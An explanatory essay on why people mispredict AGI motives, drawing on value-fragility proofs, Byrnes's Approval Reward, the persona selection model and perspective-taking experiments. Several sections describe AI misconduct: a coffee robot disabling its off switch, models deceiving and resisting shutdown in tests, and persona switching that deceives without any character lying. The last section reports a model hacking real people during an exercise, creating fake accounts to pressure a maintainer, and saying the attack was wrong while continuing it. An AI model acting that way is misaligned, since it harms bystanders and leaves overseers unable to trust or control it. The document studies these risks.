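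Bensinger's AI understands its orders but isn't motivated to follow them. One critic objected that such an AI makes no sense, because if it can't see that "make humans happy" rules out something every human is begging it not to do, it has misunderstood a simple sentence and isn't going to outwit humanity. This is a fair objection to stories in which an AI misreads its orders, but it doesn't apply to Bensinger's AI.

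Language models give the critics a better argument. These models usually do what people mean, as well as understand it, because developers trained them to follow instructions. That training was possible long before the models were capable enough to be very dangerous, so people can teach a machine what they want without waiting for a superintelligence. But a model that understands an instruction may still not follow it. Earlier versions of ChatGPT tended to write rhyming poems when asked for ones that didn't rhyme, although they could point out the rhymes afterwards. Yudkowsky has said that he always expected superintelligent systems to predict human preferences well, and that the question is how easily people can make them care about those preferences.

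A forecaster who assumes that an AGI will obey an instruction because it understands it is projecting a motive rather than knowledge. Friends and colleagues who understand a request usually have some wish to help, perhaps partly because of the drive for approval that Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward. People probably carry this expectation over to an AGI. He et al.'s results don't test this step, because their participants predicted how a chatbot would divide money, not whether it would act on an instruction it had understood.

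### Urges that are missing or stronger than ours

*Sympathetic Minds* distinguishes empathy from sympathy, which usually go together in people. Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by imitating it, and "sympathy" for sharing its feelings, such as wincing when a friend gets hurt. He suggests that sympathy may have begun with relatives and later extended to allies. Sympathy leads people to help in many different ways because it is so general. Vampire bats have a specific habit of sharing blood with allies, but a person who is happy when their friends are happy will also defend them and keep them company.

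An AI could predict people without sharing their feelings by running a separate model of a person that has no effect on its own goals. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips but which still needs human help. It would learn which actions please people, as someone might learn which levers make a machine pay out coins. It might display a smile if that made people easier to manipulate. An observer who took the smile for friendliness would be making the same kind of mistake as an owner who reads a dog's fear as guilt.

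*In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would most reduce the value of the future. People could easily attribute boredom to an AGI without noticing. They imagine growing sick of doing the same pleasant thing ten thousand times and expect the AGI to move on too.

The closest evidence is about temporary states such as hunger. Hungry people overestimate how much they will want an unhealthy snack when they are full, a mild case of expecting an urge that won't be there. Calm people underestimate the effects of hunger, embarrassment and social pressure. If an AGI had an overwhelming drive to finish its task, they might underestimate the effect of that drive too, and expect the AGI to stop where a reasonable person would.

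The people in these experiments had been both hungry and full thousands of times, but nobody knows what it is like never to have felt boredom. A forecaster would probably make a larger error about a state they can never enter, though nobody has measured α for such a state. An AGI may not even have states that rise and fall the way hunger does.

### A budget for three goods

A forecaster can make a seemingly modest error about an AGI's values and miss a large loss. In an invented example, a person and an AGI each have a budget of 30 to spread over health, knowledge and friendship. The person values all three equally and spends 10 on each. The AGI has the same values, except that it is indifferent to friendship, so it spends 15 each on health and knowledge and nothing on friendship.

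A forecaster starts from the human choice and moves a fraction *r* of the way toward the AGI's. He and colleagues measured an *r* of 0.08 to 0.20 for GPT-4o, so suppose it is 0.15 here. The forecaster predicts:

**health and knowledge: 10 + 0.15 × (15 − 10) = 10.75 each**

**friendship: 10 + 0.15 × (0 − 10) = 8.5**

The forecaster has noticed that the AGI cares less about friendship, but expects only a small cut.

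Suppose human value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on each good, so that each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. The person's own choice is then worth 3 × √10, or 9.49. The predicted choice is worth 2 × √10.75 + √8.5, or 9.47, a loss of about 0.1%. The AGI's actual choice is worth 2 × √15, or 7.75, a loss of about 18%. The actual cut in friendship is less than seven times the predicted cut but does about 125 times as much harm.

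The harm grows much faster than the cut in friendship because small departures from the best choice do very little harm. Moving the first unit from friendship to health adds almost as much value as it removes. As friendship approaches zero, each further unit removed does more harm.

If each good is instead worth the logarithm of its amount, the real loss has no limit, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the amount approaches zero. Percentages of value are then useless for comparison, so the table gives the size of the evenly divided budget that would be just as good for the person.

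| How human value depends on the goods | Predicted choice is as good as | AGI's actual choice is as good as |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 30 |
| Sum of square roots | 29.9 | 20 |
| Sum of logarithms | 29.8 | 0 |
| Only the scarcest good counts | 25.5 | 0 |

The AGI behaves the same way in every row, but the rows differ in how far extra health and knowledge can make up for having no friendship. The AGI's indifference to friendship does no harm if they can replace it completely, but the person loses everything if nothing can replace it. With logarithmic utility, the forecaster expects a loss equivalent to less than 1% of the budget, when the person actually loses everything.

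The example favours a bad outcome by assuming that the AGI controls the whole budget, that nobody corrects it, and that it doesn't care about friendship at all. If it gave friendship half the weight that the person does, and value grew with the square root of spending, it would spend 3.3 on friendship and 13.3 on each of the other two goods. The person would then lose only about 4% of the value. Applying the *r* of 0.15 to an AGI is also a guess, since that figure comes from people predicting an old chatbot's choices about small sums of money.

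### How fragile human values are

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. This in effect places human values near the bottom of that table. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Another might seek the feeling of love or discovery without caring whether the lover or the fact was real. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would leave the future almost worthless, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

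*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares getting values slightly wrong to misdialing a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because correct digits can't make up for a wrong one, and whether our values work the same way is the point in dispute.

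Yudkowsky thinks that people resist his conclusion partly because they project. They say a superintelligence would surely see that endless repetition is pointless, or they argue that boredom must be universal because it is useful. He replies that most goal-driven agents would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

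*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine pursues a goal that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly to increase an attribute its goal includes, as the AGI did with friendship.

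An attribute at its lowest level isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss can become arbitrarily large in the budget with logarithms. With square roots it stays limited, because spending can't fall below zero and having no friendship is only moderately bad. They also showed that people can avoid the loss by keeping the machine from affecting the omitted attributes, or in some cases by continuing to update its goal, so the theorem is about a machine that people leave alone with a fixed goal.

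In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that these conditions don't identify when harm occurs. In one of his examples, a person cares about the sum of happiness and beauty, but a machine maximises only happiness, producing about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. A person who started with 3 units of each is worse off, but one who started with 2 of each is slightly better off, even though the example meets the theorem's main condition. That condition also rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, although a machine can clearly do harm on such a scale too.

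Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the machine's goal omits something that is now above its minimum, and reducing it to that minimum would leave us worse off than we are now, whatever else improved. Then maximising that goal will eventually make things worse. In the budget with square roots, the AGI's choice is as good as having about 6.7 of each good. People would therefore lose by handing over their affairs if they already have 7 of each, but gain if they have 6. Neth's result doesn't show how soon the harm would come.

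An AGI could also do harm while caring about everything that people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value all the right things but trade them off differently than people do. It proves that for any outcome in which nothing people care about can improve without something else getting worse, some values of this kind would lead a powerful enough agent to that outcome, no matter how much people dislike it. In one example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but could still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

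The same thing can happen in the budget if an AGI values all three goods but treats them as interchangeable and gives health 1% more weight than the others. It will spend all 30 on health. If each good's value to the person is the square root of the amount spent on it, the person loses 42% of the total value, more than twice the loss under the AGI that cares nothing for friendship.

These results show what could happen, not how likely it is. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, questions whether getting human values slightly wrong would make most futures worthless. She points out that the usual examples involve particular mistakes, such as leaving out boredom or consciousness. An AI that learned values from many examples might instead get many things a little wrong without missing any entirely, like the AGI that gave friendship half its proper weight. People's values differ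 too, yet most of us wouldn't expect a future designed by a thoughtful neighbour to be worthless. An AGI that wanted only a limited amount of something might also leave most resources to us.

Cross and colleagues accept that their proofs don't show how often training would produce catastrophic values, and that one of their constructions isn't very natural. The proofs are a good reason not to assume that a small difference in values will have small effects, but they don't justify assuming the worst, because the outcome depends on how an AGI's values differ from ours and how much it controls.

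### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose people look after friendship themselves at first, and let the AGI from the budget example divide 20 between health and knowledge. The person would spend 10 on each, and so would the AGI. After a thousand such decisions, the AGI would have matched the person every time, but none of them would have tested whether it cares about friendship.

A forecaster could easily read too much into that record. Say they start with a 50% probability that the AGI shares their values, and think that an AGI with different values would agree with them 90% of the time. After 30 agreements, Bayes's rule gives:

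**1 ÷ (1 + 0.9³⁰) = 0.96**

The forecaster is now 96% confident. But an AGI indifferent to friendship would have agreed in all 30 cases, so if that is the difference the forecaster should worry about, the probability is still 50%. The calculation was right, but it assumed that the 30 decisions were a fair sample of the cases where the two sets of values might conflict.

Cross and colleagues give an example with two trains and two switches, which have four settings. People most want both trains to go straight, and they mind somewhat if one turns. If both turn, the trains crash. An AI could value the other three settings exactly as people do and still rate the crash best. With 20 switches, there would be more than a million settings. An AI could agree with people about all of them except the worst, but if it rated that one best and was a powerful enough optimiser, it would still choose it.

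Results can also improve before they get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a system that recommends content. Its goal included advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but left out content diversity and community well-being. As the system pursued this goal, total value to people rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would have wanted to give it more control.

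A system with a small budget and close supervision has few chances to sacrifice something people value. This makes ordinary use safe, but it also means that a difference in values may become visible only when the system controls much more. People may also project more onto an AGI as it comes to seem more like them. If so, each time it agreed with them, they would become less likely to look for a difference.

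Agreement still rules out an AGI that would have behaved differently in the cases people have seen. If the AGI had 30 chances to gain health and knowledge by cutting friendship and took none of them, that would be much better evidence, provided it wasn't holding back because it knew people were watching.

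## When one's own mind is a usable model of an AGI

An AGI could resemble the people predicting it in several ways. It might learn the way people do, find the same things rewarding, or pick up human habits from human writing. It could have any one of these similarities without the others.

### The same learning method with different rewards

A brain-like AGI would learn much as people do, but the safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects people to mispredict it badly. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he argues that much of what seems natural to us comes from a reward the AGI would probably lack.

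In Byrnes's account, the brain is a reinforcement learner, meaning it learns to repeat whatever brings reward. Evolution supplied the basic rewards, such as the reward for eating when hungry, and Approval Reward is one of them. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Zoe's friend feels good when Zoe seems pleased with them and bad when she seems annoyed. The reward then spreads to occasions when Zoe is absent and the friend imagines what she would think. This is why people can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching. He thinks Approval Reward probably affects most people thousands of times a day, which makes a mind without it hard to imagine.

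Most reinforcement learning in computers works differently. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes argues that the robot would learn to want the engineer to notice it following the rules, and would willingly break them when the engineer wasn't watching. Approval Reward has a different effect because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as their visible behaviour. Designers might be able to build something like it into an AGI, but they don't yet know how, and Byrnes doesn't expect them to do so by default.

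One of Byrnes's six examples is the intuition that it is normal, and often good, for people's goals to change. A student who wanted to be rich may gladly come to care more about teaching. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist any such change, because if it stopped wanting a cure, it would stop working on one. Byrnes attributes this difference to the source of desires about desires. The AI's come from its original goal, since wanting something usually helps to get it, while people's come mostly from Approval Reward. We want to have the desires that our friends and idols would admire if they could read our minds, and friends often admire personal growth.

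Byrnes thinks an AGI would not get used to changes in its rewards, even if its designers made them often, because its plans at any moment serve the desires it has then, and those plans will usually go worse if the desires change. He admits that Approval Reward can also make people hold on to a goal, for instance when they hope to impress a particular person one day.

Another example is the intuition that helpfulness and deference come naturally. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that if normal people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, they would try to help in some other way. Byrnes agrees, but thinks this is true only because normal people have Approval Reward. If a manager adds chlorine to a town's water to prevent disease and receives angry letters, the letters are unpleasant in themselves, so the manager feels some pressure to change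 the plan even before working out whether the residents are right. An AGI that cared only about preventing disease would treat the anger as a fact to plan around. It might switch to another method if the residents could shut down the plant, but it would have just as much reason to hide the chlorine.

The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes for Approval Reward is a hypothesis, but his forecast assumes only that something innate makes people care about approval and that designers won't reproduce it by accident. Sociopaths are some evidence for the first assumption. Byrnes thinks they have very weak Approval Reward, yet they can plan and learn well enough to rise high in institutions.

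Copying human drives into an AGI wouldn't guarantee human behaviour either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that an AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. It might be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on their welfare. He also discusses Sympathy Reward, his term for a drive that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. On its own, this drive could lead a powerful AGI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. People's concern for approval normally rules out such plans, so a forecaster who imagined being very sympathetic would probably overlook this one.

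### Whether empathy comes free with the learning method

Byrnes assumes that concern for others needs its own reward, but Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that it arises without one. The brain represents each situation as a pattern of activity, and similar situations have similar patterns. Because nobody can experience every situation, the brain learns to predict how rewarding a new one will be from its similarity to familiar ones. The pattern for "I am in pain" overlaps with the pattern for "she is in pain", so the brain predicts that her pain will be bad too. Even a creature with purely selfish rewards would therefore come to dislike the suffering of others. It could avoid confusing their pain with its own by keeping separate concepts for itself and everyone else, but that would at least double what it had to store and learn.

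This theory predicts more empathy for creatures that seem similar to oneself, and people do empathise more with their own groups and with closely related species. It also predicts that empathy will be common among mammals. Rats, for example, will stop pulling a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat. By the same reasoning, an AGI might care about people if it represented our experiences much as it represented its own. Training on human writing could make these representations more similar, though the lack of a human body could keep them different.

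Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to tell similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like one don't like the other by mistake. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" also have something in common, but the person thinking them tastes tofu only in the first case. Suppose a meal of tofu is worth 10 to a child, who at first expects a reward of 4 from watching Ahmed eat one but gets 0. If each meal the child watches halves the error, the prediction falls to 2, then 1, and is about 0.1 after five meals.

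Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness probably activates some of the same neurons as being happy, and that evolution may have used this overlap to build real empathy. He disagrees with Millidge about whether concern for others would last without a special mechanism to protect it.

A reader suggested that a very social species needs no such mechanism. A child does better when its parents are well, so experience would keep teaching it that other people's welfare is good for it. Byrnes answers that people drop childhood lessons once they no longer apply. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. If caring about parents were only a lesson of this kind, adults would stop caring about them once they no longer depended on them.

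Byrnes has the better argument where experience keeps correcting the prediction. His argument is weaker for events an agent has only imagined, because nothing has corrected those predictions yet. The animal evidence doesn't help much to decide between them, since an evolved mechanism could be just as widespread among mammals. A better test would be to train artificial agents with selfish rewards alongside one another. If they still avoided harming each other after long training, with nothing in their design to protect that concern, Millidge would probably be right. Even then, an AGI might learn to suppress its empathy. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded with empathy to both groups and then inhibited their response to the other side.

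### Language models and the characters in human writing

An AGI that grew out of today's language models would resemble people for another reason. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this resemblance in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people. Suppose a story's next line is David's reply to an ex-colleague who has asked him for a recommendation for a job David secretly wants. To predict the reply, the model has to keep track of what David knows and wants. By predicting text like this, it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Developers then train it to give good answers, which on this theory selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the whole network, but sensible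 to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with David.

The best evidence for the theory is how training in one area changes behaviour in others. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if one asks what kind of person would act this way. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request is just doing what was asked. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

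Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after training had made the model behave maliciously. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting this pattern, which also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

This makes human psychology a fair guide to the Assistant, but not any particular person's own choices. The Assistant doesn't fully meet Dawes's same-population condition, because developers shape it to be unusually patient and obliging rather than picking it at random. It could therefore be thoroughly human-like and still choose differently from most people. Asking how a very helpful character would divide money might have predicted GPT-4o's generous gifts better, though it would have failed for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave nothing.

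### How deep the resemblance goes

Language models also make mistakes that people rarely make. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one version of Claude denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then corrected itself in the next line. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the correct temperature. On this view, the network makes errors when portraying a competent Assistant because it lacks the ability to portray one accurately. That is plausible, but the theory can explain almost any odd behaviour after the fact, and a forecaster needs to know in advance when the network will make such errors.

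A more serious possibility is that the network has goals of its own. Some people picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask that it could take off. In the view at the other extreme, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

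In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a harmless problem about dice; if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that Claude preferred, even though it was writing the user's words. The same model before its assistant training usually gave the two outcomes close to even odds. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the model's writing, or the network may have acquired those preferences itself.

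A system could also deceive people without any character in it telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it may learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. Bob honestly says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. A forecaster could imagine being either character and find no dishonesty.

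Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory became less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased this later training. They still think it could fail if developers train AIs for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Some pessimists expect the models' concern for approval to break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* mentions signs of a less familiar motive in AI systems, "fitness-seeking". Its example is an AI that wants a grader to score its behaviour highly, whereas students usually want high marks for the sake of something else.

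### Whether there is anyone to empathise with

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that people who try to take a chatbot's point of view find only their own. She considers three accounts of empathy: responding to another's emotions, understanding what they value in the particular way they value it, and grasping what they believe. On the second account, to understand why an activist called Sarah is torn between law school and her local beach clean-ups, we have to know what that community means to her, not just that she values community. Currie argues that empathy with ChatGPT fails on all three accounts because it has no emotions, values or beliefs of the relevant kinds, and she concludes that its point of view "does not exist independent of our projection".

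Part of Currie's evidence is that ChatGPT denied having personal preferences when asked whether love is a good value. She recognises that this is weak evidence, because developers may train a chatbot to say it. Her claim that ChatGPT can't reason about relations such as "less than" no longer holds for the leading models. She also accepts that we can empathise with characters in novels, since we can imagine what they want. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is much like such a character. Currie could reply that a novelist gives a character definite goals, but Anthropic has also written a long description of the character it wants Claude to have.

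Even if Currie is right, simulation could still work for prediction. A reader can often guess what Hamlet will say next, although there is no real Hamlet to empathize with. A forecaster only needs the imagined reaction to match what the system does.

### Safe motives that people can't easily imagine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to us. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that the drives may well be strange but doubts the rest. To follow instructions safely, an AI has to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually meets, but it doesn't have to want the same future as we do.

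Carlsmith compares such refusals to those of an honest person, who won't tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five later. The person is judging the action in front of them, not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could make such judgments in an inhuman way and still be reliable enough. Image-recognition systems misclassify doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet work well on most ordinary ones. He also thinks pessimists are inconsistent when they treat the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

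He concedes that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An AGI could therefore be safe and still be very hard to simulate mentally. People would then have to rely on its record and on tests, and would have little idea why it refused to do certain things.

### Charges of projection from both sides

In 2015, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who fear an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and argued that being clever is not the same as wanting power. In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly that humans evolved a drive to dominate as social animals competing with one another, and that machines have no such history. Byrnes describes a related argument by Jeff Hawkins, who thinks that urges come from the brainstem and desires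 from the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and partly for that reason dismisses the risk of extinction from AGI.

The charge of projection is fair against anyone who expects an AGI to resent its servitude or crave status just because a person would. But the main argument for expecting a takeover doesn't depend on such motives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95 and disabling it has a value of 1, so the robot disables it without any wish to dominate or fear of death.

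LeCun replied that designers would build safeguards into the robot's goals. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.1, doing so is worth only 0.9, and the robot leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, leaving it alone is worth only 0.8, and the robot disables it again. The penalty works only while it exceeds the robot's expected loss from a shutdown. Carlsmith's honest agent would be safer because it refuses without doing this calculation. Carlsmith criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that a superintelligence could take over so easily that even a slight wish for power would be enough. Pointing out that people are projecting doesn't settle this dispute about how machines will plan and what will restrain them.

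If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, as Pinker argues, it doesn't bring kindness either, so his argument also undermines trust in AI. Byrnes thinks that dominance-seeking comes mainly from a separate social drive, so a brain-like AGI could lack both that drive and Approval Reward. The charge of projection is weaker for language models, whether people expect ambition or decency from them, because they could have learned both from human writing. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as paranoia and resentment. When they led Claude Opus 4 to reveal a secret goal, it named making paperclips, which it had almost certainly picked up from stories about AI.

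Carlsmith also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI treat the machines as outsiders and want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Hostility to outsiders could make people too suspicious of an AGI, but it doesn't affect whether the coffee robot would disable its switch.

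The same test applies to trust in AI. Someone who expects an AGI to respect the law because decent people do is assuming that it shares a human motive. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people care about following and enforcing social norms for their own sake, and argues that courts and police forces work only because honest members can expose the corrupt ones. Someone who expects the AGI to obey to avoid punishment isn't projecting, but must assume that people will remain able to catch it. Someone who points to the mostly good behaviour of language models is relying on evidence about training, which may or may not hold for more powerful systems.

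To help decide between these views, researchers could give a capable AI the means to disable its off switch, and vary whether doing so would help with its task. If it left the switch alone even when a shutdown would ruin the task, that would favour Pinker and LeCun. If it disabled the switch only when this helped, that would favour Russell. If it disabled the switch even when it gained nothing, it would seem to have acquired a drive for survival or power, perhaps from human writing. Carlsmith notes that AIs have already deceived people and resisted shutdown in some tests. Most seemed to be trying to finish a task or serve some other recognisable goal, though a few may have valued power or survival in itself. Those systems, at least, are therefore unlikely to leave the switch alone when a shutdown would ruin their task.

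It is harder to test whether an AI's decency would survive if it became much more powerful than people. Byrnes sees arguments both ways. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, but a superintelligence might find that idea absurd, and then nothing would hold it back. On the other hand, people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon hero, neither of whom will expose them. But one reader told Byrnes that he had replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional one of his own choosing, and soon felt proud of acting selfishly. If an AI stayed honest when it had good reason to think nobody could ever discover a lie, and it didn't suspect a test, that would be evidence for the optimists.

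## Which corrections reduce the errors

The usual advice for understanding someone is to imagine being in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking*. They also described some of the tasks to 336 people online, of whom about 68% expected the advice to make participants more accurate and 16% expected it to make them less accurate.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a photograph, telling real smiles from fake ones, or trying to spot lies. Those told to adopt the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so, but they were less accurate than people given no instruction, by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given the instruction would outscore a random person without it only about 43% of the time. The drop in accuracy was statistically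 significant in only four of 17 comparisons, and one repeat of the smile test gave the opposite result, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm. Telling people to think hard or to mimic the target's expression didn't help either.

In the next nine experiments, which used couples, friends and people who had just had a conversation, telling participants to imagine the other person's perspective again didn't consistently make their predictions more accurate. Knowing too little about the other person may therefore not be the only reason the instruction failed with strangers. In the last experiment, some participants could ask the other person directly, and this made their predictions more accurate, while imagining the person's perspective did not.

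The instruction did make people less egocentric, for instance in the story about Vicki's violin. But projecting less helps only if people can replace their own answer with a better one. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had simply assumed that their partner agreed with them. Eyal and her co-authors point out that many earlier experiments used pairs who were known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers. In such cases, any instruction that reduces projection will improve predictions, even if it gives people no insight into the other person.

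### Reports from people who have been there

A forecaster can sometimes ask someone who has already faced the situation. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had undergraduates predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 students) or an evaluation by their peers (88 students). Some had information about the event, while others knew only how another student had reacted to it. Those who knew only the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings more accurately.

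Another person's report of an experience is a better guide than imagination whenever people differ from one another less than imagination differs from experience. For example, the host who has just eaten predicts that a later meal will be worth 6.8, when it will really be worth 10. If a hungry stranger reports that the same meal is worth 9 to them, using that report reduces the error from 3.2 to 1, even though the stranger's taste is slightly different.

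Both the participants and independent judges expected information about the event to be more useful. According to Time, people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate those predictions were.

### Time, prizes, warnings and shared states

Some of the experiments in earlier sections also measured how much a correction reduced the error. They used different tasks and measures, so the percentages here give only a rough ranking of the corrections.

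| Correction | What people predicted | Bias without it | Bias with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think | How a listener would take Tom's message | 38-point gap | 5-point gap | 87% |
| $50 prize for accuracy | How many tasters could tell Coke from Pepsi | 14.8 points | 4.4 points | 70% |
| Trading in a market | Other students' earnings forecasts | Weight of 0.6 | Weight of 0.3 | 50% |
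| Warning, correct answers, or both | How many adults agree with a statement | Correlation of 0.16 | No significant change | None detected |

The first figure overstates the effect because the comparison group had only three seconds to answer. Feedback has had mixed results. It reduced the curse of knowledge in one puzzle experiment, but what the buyers' agents learned about mugs did not carry over to other objects. The students in Krueger and Clement's study kept projecting even when they had statistical information about others. People who were comfortable could not correct their memory of pain when researchers told them to.

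Putting the predictor in the target's state helps more, as it did for the tired workers and for the buyers' agents who received a mug. But it doesn't eliminate the error. People who faced a real offer to dance in public still predicted that almost four times as many others would accept as actually did.

Prizes reduce errors only if people already have the knowledge they need. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a survey of more than 200 specialists in A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of a web page to different users to see which does better. The specialists guessed the results of eight real tests and could win a prize by getting six right. Nobody won, and they got 2.3 right on average.

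Combining many people's predictions may not help either. In a separate test, 15 experts predicted 50 results, and their majority vote was right 24 times. They agreed with one another far more than with the results. If *n* experts make judgments that correlate at *c*, they are worth this many independent experts:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)**

Here *c* was 0.54, so the 15 experts were equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent experts. Even a thousand such experts would be equivalent to fewer than two. The same could happen with forecasts of an AGI. If every forecaster has a human dislike of repetition and assumes the AGI shares it, averaging their forecasts will not remove the mistake.

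### Asking an AI what it would do

Asking works well with people because their answers usually reflect what they think. With an AI, it works only as well as the AI's answers match its conduct. An accident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to check how closely they match.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack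 caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

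After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 it still attacked in every run, so anyone who relied on its answer to predict its behaviour would have been wrong every time. The information about the victim had no effect on the attacks that the researchers could detect. They then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to three runs in 25.

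A person who admits that an action would hurt a stranger usually feels some reluctance to do it, and a forecaster could easily assume the same of a model. People don't always act on their moral judgments either. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the gap between judgment and action in language models, notes that psychologists have studied this gap in people since at least 1980. But a gap this complete would be surprising in a person who had just explained why the action was wrong.

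Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. The gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. All the tests involved hacking, so the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work.

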